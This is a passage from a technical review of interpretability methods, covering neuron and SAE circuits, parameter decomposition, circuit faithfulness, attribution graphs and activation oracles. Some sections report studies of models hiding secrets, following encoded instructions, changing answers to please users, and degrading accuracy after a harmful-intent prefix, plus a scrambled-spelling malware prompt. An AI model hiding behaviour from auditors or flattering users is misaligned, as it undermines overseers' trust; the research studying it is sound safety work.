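Arora and colleagues had already compared neurons directly with SAE features in work first released in November 2025. Their task requires the model to make a verb agree with its subject. For instance, it should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated effect on this preference, kept the top-ranked units as the circuit, and set the others to their average values. If the circuit is good, the model keeps the preference when only the circuit remains and loses it when only the circuit is removed.

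Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons, although the output has no privileged axes. Measuring the neurons themselves, before the block's last matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when Arora and colleagues ranked them with integrated gradients. The difference disappeared when they switched to relevance patching, which takes one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. About 200 neurons, from a model with more than 450,000 at each token position, then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

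The neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features because they leave no reconstruction error. In the comparison, an SAE circuit could include the error as an extra part, but nobody can say what that part means.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of a given city's state. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from the city to the state, and steering these groups changed the answer. This result makes it more likely that the neurons in such circuits have roles that people can describe. The agreement results alone can't establish that, because a circuit of only 200 neurons could still consist of neurons whose roles no one can describe.

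### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs might still add the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, therefore used the Jacobian lens to interpret the vector that each neuron writes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the first word of the tool's name, "John the Ripper", and the name of the evangelist. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

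In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would pass the test without ever adding both together. The result also covers only concepts that can be expressed in words using the lens.

They answer the other two objections partly with interventions. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are indeed distributed. But most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it.

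A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons as detectors and as steering vectors. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the earlier evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

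### Fewer in proportion, more in number

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token.

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of dense models, which have no experts. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

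| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers don't contradict the circuits of 200 neurons, because the two experiments measure different things. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the model's preference between two forms of a verb. They also fixed each removed neuron's activation at its average, so removing a neuron whose activation hardly varies across the sentences has almost no effect. The 23-model study had to preserve the model's predictions of all text, and it set the removed neurons to zero. One choice can therefore have a short explanation even if the whole prediction needs a very long one. The rising numbers don't settle Cammarata's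 main claim, that each neuron has a function people can understand, but they weaken the suggestion that sparsity makes models easy to read.

The study also disputes how Tigges and colleagues counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and they left it untouched and uncounted. Counting it raises the share of active neurons that they kept from 7.8% to about 18%, which implies a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons per layer:

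(320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) ≈ 18%

Ranking all the neurons together, including the shared ones, lowers the fraction needed for the same loss to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure implies.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons seem to respond to few distinct tokens, but the router limits which tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

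In another reply, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers most need explanations of unusual behaviour, and would like the tests repeated on text containing jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Average loss could easily hide a problem, because removing weak activations that matter on only one token in a thousand may ruin the prediction of that token and barely change the average.

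Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much even if it is right. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda told the magazine that the work is interesting but does little to change his overall view of the field. He also thinks that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter. That is a serious gap, because someone who understands each neuron may still not understand what the neurons do together. His 90% estimate still needs an independent test, which the group behind the 23-model study has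 announced.

### Decomposing the weights

Even perfect labels for neurons or features would not explain how these units affect one another. A researcher can find out by multiplying one unit's output vector by another's input weights. In the earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions, A writes along (1, 0) and a later unit detects B along (−0.5, 0.87), so the connection between them has a strength of −0.5, even if A and B never occur together. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many feature connections that the model never used across millions of tokens.

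Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by making pieces of the weights themselves the units. It looks for pieces that add up to the model's weights, such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Take the matrix

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = [[2, 2], [2, 2]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

and suppose that its input is always a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The first piece turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (0, 0). The second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). Each input needs only one piece, and the other can change freely without affecting the output. Splitting the matrix by rows or columns would not achieve this, since every input would need both parts.

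Each of these pieces is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column U and a row Vᵀ. Multiplying an input by it gives U scaled by the input's dot product with V. Splitting an MLP's matrices by neuron is a special case. A neuron with output vector w contributes the rank-one matrix w eᵀ, where e has a 1 in the neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. These matrices add up to the MLP's output matrix. Parameter decomposition searches for a split that may need fewer pieces per input than the neurons do.

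The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every component its own full set of matrices spanning all layers, so each component took up as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a subcomponent needs 5,000 numbers instead of 4 million. A later step must then group the subcomponents that the model uses together.

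The method is called "stochastic" because it tests whether subcomponents are unnecessary on an input by scaling them by random amounts during training and penalising any change in the output. Random scaling can miss combinations whose removal would change the output a lot. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, 50 each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 each subtract 0.1, so they cancel. Scaling each by a random amount between 0 and 1 typically changes the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that add to it lowers it by 5.

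*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them. This training should also prevent feature splitting. A transcoder can have one full-strength feature for poodles and another for terriers, because only one is active at a time. But two full-strength copies of the same weights would add up to twice the original, so the method would need a third piece to subtract the surplus. Removing some of these pieces without the others would then change the output.

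Researchers at Goodfire applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training, and the model needed about 205 of them at a typical position. Compared with transcoders, the decomposition gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, was about equally interpretable, and showed less feature splitting. The researchers then hand-edited the weights in the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, which tests their understanding more directly than describing examples does.

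Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which has no neurons. Many of the subcomponents in attention layers span several heads. For example, one query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and combines with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Analyzing each head separately would split this computation across heads.

Linda Linsefors, who worked on VPD, sees its results as support for the neuron basis. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but thinks that superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. VPD found fewer subcomponents in use in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons, whereas a model with many more mechanisms than neurons should yield more. The count is only suggestive, because VPD's training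 rewards using few subcomponents and so may miss mechanisms that the model rarely needs.

The largest obstacle is scale, since the model that Tigges and colleagues studied has about 500 times as many parameters as this one. A decomposition also needs its own training run, in which the method repeatedly runs the model with parts removed, while neurons need no extra training. A decomposition that withstands the worst removals on the training text may also fail to withstand them on a jailbreak.

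### An experiment to separate the three units

No published test compares neurons, SAE or transcoder features, and weight subcomponents on equal terms. The 67-million-parameter model would be a good place to start, because it is small enough for all three. Each type of unit should get the same total length of description, written by the same AI agent from the same text. This would be fairer than counting active units, since a subcomponent, a feature and a neuron may take different amounts of explaining. A second agent would then use only the descriptions to predict how the model's output changes when researchers alter a prompt or fine-tune the model. These changes favour none of the three, whereas removing a neuron would favour neurons. The predictions should cover unusual text, and the score should be lowered for any reconstruction error the units leave. Repeating the test on randomly rotated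 neurons and on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from the agents.

Researchers could run a sharper test on a neuron with two modes. Suppose the Colorado neuron's tornado mode matters for some predictions. If the neuron is the right unit, both modes should depend on the same computation, and an edit that removes one should damage the other. If features or weight subcomponents are better units, researchers should be able to identify the tornado part in advance and remove it without damaging predictions about Colorado. Repeating this on many neurons, with equally large edits along random directions for comparison, would show how often a neuron has separable parts.

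## Circuits and attribution graphs

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to identify a model's neurons, features or weight components, and also find out which of them take part in the behaviour and how they influence one another. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Early circuits consisted of whole attention heads, and each covered one type of sentence. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, consist of features, and each covers a single prompt.

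### Three tests of a circuit

To run a circuit C on its own, researchers ablate everything in the model M that lies outside it. They then compute F(C), the average score on the task, which is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three tests:

- A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
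- It is complete if the two still perform alike after losing the same parts, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's nodes.
- It is minimal if every node matters. For each node v, there must be some set K of other nodes such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score a lot.

Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The circuit {A} is faithful, because A alone gives the right output. But it is incomplete, because without A the circuit always outputs 0, while the full model still gives the right output through B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because removing A after B destroys the behaviour, even though removing A alone changes nothing.

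### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these tests on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. On prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Three of the classes carry out the main steps:

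1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) copy this information to the last position, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John". They mostly pass on where the first "John" stands, rather than the name itself.
3. Name movers at the last position attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

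The other classes include the backup heads already described and a pair of heads that lower the logit of the right name.

When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. It passed when they removed random sets of heads or entire classes of heads, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits between the circuit and the model. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was just as faithful, but removing random sets was enough to show it was incomplete.

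The best evidence for the circuit is a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

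Later work showed how much the 87% figure depends on the measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with different ablations. The score fell when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. This version of the test also most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

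A circuit's faithfulness score depends even on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, and a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating the circuit's percentage of the model's logit difference on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In GPT-2 Small, these percentages varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

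Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the true circuit was known. In one of them, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. They conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only when the ablation is also specified.

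*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies that found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs and that circuits computed for single prompts fall into several families. The original circuit may therefore be an average over mechanisms the model uses on different sentences.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic problem is that very different circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its outputs perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways. Starting from a candidate algorithm did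 not give a unique explanation either. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network with two neurons per layer had 38 combinations of circuit and reading, and the median network with five had 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they use the same weights for many tasks.

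These counts required circuits to be faithful but not complete. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that a circuit that is both should be relatively unique, and the network with nodes A and B shows why. Both {A} and {B} are faithful, and they are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help to choose between them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues prove that interventions on single nodes settle this case. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 leaves the model's output at 1 but changes the output of circuit {A} to 0. Checking every subset of nodes soon becomes impractical in larger circuits, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

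In language models, researchers can sample circuits but not list them all. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong when two faithful circuits share few of their connections. Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They had models continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". They used five sets of tokens, four from different frequency bands in the training data and one mixed. To find each circuit, they used an automated method that removed the connections that mattered least. They ran it three times for each set of tokens in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

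Circuits found on one band generally worked on the others, although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method samples from many interchangeable circuits for one mechanism. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference.

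Many earlier studies could not have noticed this, because they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search had rejected. Keeping the rejected connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation by token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) says that existing discovery methods also ignore it.

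*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. It varied defensible analysis choices rather than token frequency, so both findings may be right. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. That works only if the explanations agree, and two circuits that agree on the test prompts may disagree on others.

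### Building a replacement model

Attention heads are also coarse units, because one head can do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds circuits out of features. Its attribution graphs combine several methods from earlier sections.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers then replace the MLPs with these reconstructions to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

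A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is unreliable on any one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as error nodes, which affect later computation but are left unexplained. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and logit exactly on that prompt.

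The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The input to each feature is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is the weight of the edge between them:

A(s → t) = aₛ · (dₛ J eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ its decoder vector and eₜ the target's encoder vector. J, the Jacobian of the frozen model, adds up every path from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads, but not through MLPs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form of the formula for single-layer transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is a sum over all the layers the source writes to.

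For example, suppose a feature at the word "Dallas" has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.5), and a feature at the last word has encoder vector (1, 3). They are connected by a single attention head, which has an attention weight of 0.6 from the last word to "Dallas" and swaps the two entries of whatever it copies. If we ignore normalisation, which would only rescale the result, the path turns (1, 0.5) into 0.6 · (0.5, 1) = (0.3, 0.6). The dot product with (1, 3) is 2.1, so the edge weight is 2 · 2.1 = 4.2. If the feature at the last word also gets −1 from another feature and 0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3.7. This is above its threshold of 3, so its activation is 3.7.

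### Exact inside the replacement

The factor 2.1 is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, so the edge weight is gradient times activation. In an ordinary network this is a first-order estimate, but here it is exact because the relation is linear. Raising the source's activation from 2 to 4 adds 4.2 to the target's input.

In an attribution graph, an edge that runs directly through the residual stream from a feature to an output token is that feature's direct logit attribution. Golden's detached Jacobian freezes attention and normalisation, as attribution graphs do, but it also freezes the MLP activation functions. This yields a single map from input to output, with no named intermediate steps.

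The graph is still not exact for the original model. If the signal at "Dallas" doubled in that model, the attention weight might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the contribution would be 12.6 instead of 8.4. The real MLPs might also respond differently from the transcoder, which was trained only to match their outputs on ordinary text. The real errors would change too, but the error nodes in the graph stay fixed.

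Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by perturbing both models. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded across layers, so the graph is much less reliable for effects in distant layers.

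A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal in stages, the graph omits those stages.

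The full graph may have millions of edges. Pruning the least influential parts cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing roughly 20% of the explained influence on the output. Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. Computing a graph is fast once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have jointly published replications and extensions on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia.

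### Dallas and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

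The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Pushing the Dallas features to negative values weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

In another case, the model continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". Replacing the planned words with "green" changed the last word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Researchers later used the Jacobian lens to find a planned rhyme in another Claude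 model, which makes it less likely that the plan is an artifact of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

An intervention can agree with a graph without being evidence for it. The intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The swap to Sacramento is convincing because it changed the output, but the researchers often needed strong interventions, and the layer range in the methods paper was chosen because it had the largest effect.

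Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes, each covering only a small part of what the model does. The method failed on a request for malware in scrambled spelling, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also show only active features. When the model recognises a famous name, features for the name suppress a feature for being unable to answer. The suppressed feature is then missing from the graph, although its inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues say that a safety audit that found no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

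### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it leaves out the reason a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B without showing how the model selected that option.

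Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. Queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream once the normalisation is fixed. If each stream is a sum of features, the attention score is therefore a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢ W_Q) · (dⱼ W_K)

A head's attention score between two positions can be split into terms for pairs of features, with one feature active at the position the head attends from and the other at the position it attends to. Each term shows how much its pair raises or lowers the score. The drawback is the number of terms, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head and pair of positions. Reconstruction errors add more terms, which no one can interpret.

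Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report one such analysis in Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The model still seemed to represent which answer was correct, since a feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The error was already present in the attention step, where the heads that usually retrieve the right answer no longer attended to it reliably.

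Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. When this feature is on the query side and harm-detecting features are on the key side, their interaction lowers the attention score. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing only its effect on the queries of some middle-layer heads.

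On this account, harm detection interferes with the search for the answer without targeting the right option. The 48.1% accuracy fits this account, because a mechanism that found the right answer and then avoided it would push accuracy on two-option questions toward zero. An ordinary attribution graph would have shown the model copying its answer from the wrong option, with no sign that refusal was involved.

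The explanation is incomplete. If harm features on the correct answer drive attention away, suppressing them there should raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening a harm feature on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread across many features, and they found that the reconstruction error also interacts with the refusal feature.

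### Features close to the cutoff

An attribution graph predicts how an intervention changes the scores of later features, on the standard assumption that the same features stay active. Removing one feature usually changes which features the next TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) selects, and Li argues that this undermines the assumption.

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only its highest-scoring feature, and two features score 1.00 and 0.98. If an intervention raises the second score by 0.05, the SAE selects the second feature instead, and the activations change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.03). The standard graph predicts no change. Li's margin graph applies the predicted changes to every score and then repeats the selection.

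For a pair of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, the median error in predicting the new activations after removing a feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error of predicting no change. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 with ReLU SAEs, whose features increase gradually from zero, so the problem comes mostly from TopK's abrupt cutoff.

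But the margin graph predicted the model's behaviour less accurately than the standard graph. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared the effect on subject–verb agreement with that of the real intervention. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for a baseline that predicted no effect. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps, even if the model's activation hardly moves. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels much of the jump, but Li's test held that error fixed.

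When an intervention appears to switch on a feature, we may therefore learn more about the SAE's cutoff than about the model. The same effect makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li rewrote one run's graph in terms of another's features and recovered 85% of it, measured by squared edge weights. This fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its active features. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed about three quarters of the drop. Li's experiments cover small models and mostly TopK SAEs. Anthropic's transcoders also have abrupt thresholds, but no one has reported the same test on them.

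### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph accounts for one output on one prompt. To show that it reflects a general mechanism, researchers have to find the same steps on other prompts. This is hard because the graphs for two prompts can contain different features even if the model does the same thing on both. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

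One way around single prompts is to compute each connection from the weights alone, as the dot product V of one feature's decoder vector with another's encoder vector. To filter out interference weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

If V is 5 but the features never occur together, the adjusted weight is 0. The adjusted weight is also 0 when one feature always prevents another from becoming active, so the formula discards the connections that explain suppression.

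The approach worked best on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of those problems. Most connections between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5. The researchers found most such connections hard to understand on general text.

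Another way is to compare many graphs, which requires automating the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the units of a graph by their roles and has a language model describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the grouping, and makes a first attempt to search many graphs for interesting ones. Its method covers one model and fifteen reference graphs. It ignores where features are active and how they influence one another, so two groups with the same label may play different roles.

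The transfer tests of Makou and colleagues suggest a way to check a proposed mechanism. Researchers could use a few graphs to work out the route from city to state to capital, specifying the features in each group, the attention that connects them and the features that must stay inactive. They would then predict the results of interventions on new cities, wordings and languages, with attention free to change. The results should include every prompt, even those whose graphs no one can read. Researchers should also make predictions from a rival circuit that fits the original prompts equally well, and the prompts where the two sets of predictions differ would be the most informative. They would also have to use the mechanism to predict when the direct path from Dallas to Austin is strong enough that replacing Texas with California no longer changes the answer.

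## Explanations written by language models

People can read an attribution graph only if its features have names, and a language model usually writes those names. Researchers now also train language models to describe activations directly, without a dictionary of features. The table lists four kinds of model-written text that researchers use as explanations.

| Text | What the writing model receives | What training or scoring rewards |
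|---|---|---|
| Label for a neuron or feature | Passages where the unit is most active | Predicting the unit's activity on other text |
| Answer from an activation oracle | Activations and a question | Matching a known answer |
| Description from a natural language autoencoder | One activation | Rebuilding the activation from the words |
| A model's report about itself | A question about its own state | Usually nothing that depends on the report's accuracy |

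### Labels from top examples

In automated labelling, a model reads the passages where a unit is most active and writes a short label, such as "legal citations". Researchers score the label by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces this procedure to a 2023 OpenAI project on the neurons of GPT-2.

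A label's score measures correlation. If a feature's top examples are all Python error messages, the labels "Python code" and "error messages" fit them equally well, and the only way to tell which is right is to test them on other kinds of text. OpenAI's researchers warned that a label may describe something that only occurs alongside what the unit does. Goodfire addressed this with AI agents that experimented on neurons before describing them. Even a perfect label describes one unit across many texts, so a reader still has to combine dozens of labels to interpret one activation.

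### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle takes activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt has one placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own state h at that token, after scaling v to the length of h:

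h_new = h + |h| · v / |v|

The training set had about a million examples of three types: questions about a hidden system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation), yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the tokens just before or after the activations.

One oracle can replace many probes, because a researcher trains it once and can then ask it about sarcasm, the user's age or anything else. However, unlike a linear probe, an oracle is a whole language model, so its answers can also come from what it learned in training or from hints in the question.

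Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had been fine-tuned to hide something. One set of models played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the secrets that way. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often guess wrongly, and answer even when their confidence is low.

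*Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares how well an oracle and a probe detect whether Qwen3-32B had changed an answer to please the user. The oracle ranked a changed answer above an unchanged one 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The probe did so 77% of the time, but it was tested on the same examples it was trained on, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

### A description that has to rebuild the activation

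Oracles need training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, learns from activations alone after an initial stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. Training then repeats four steps:

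1. The verbalizer receives one activation h, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer h came from, receives only the description. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its state at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
3. The software computes the squared distance |h − ĥ|².
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to shrink this distance. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement: training makes descriptions that led to a smaller distance more likely.

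Unmodified copies of the model are a poor starting point for training. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on activations paired with these descriptions. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it had learned from them.

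The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

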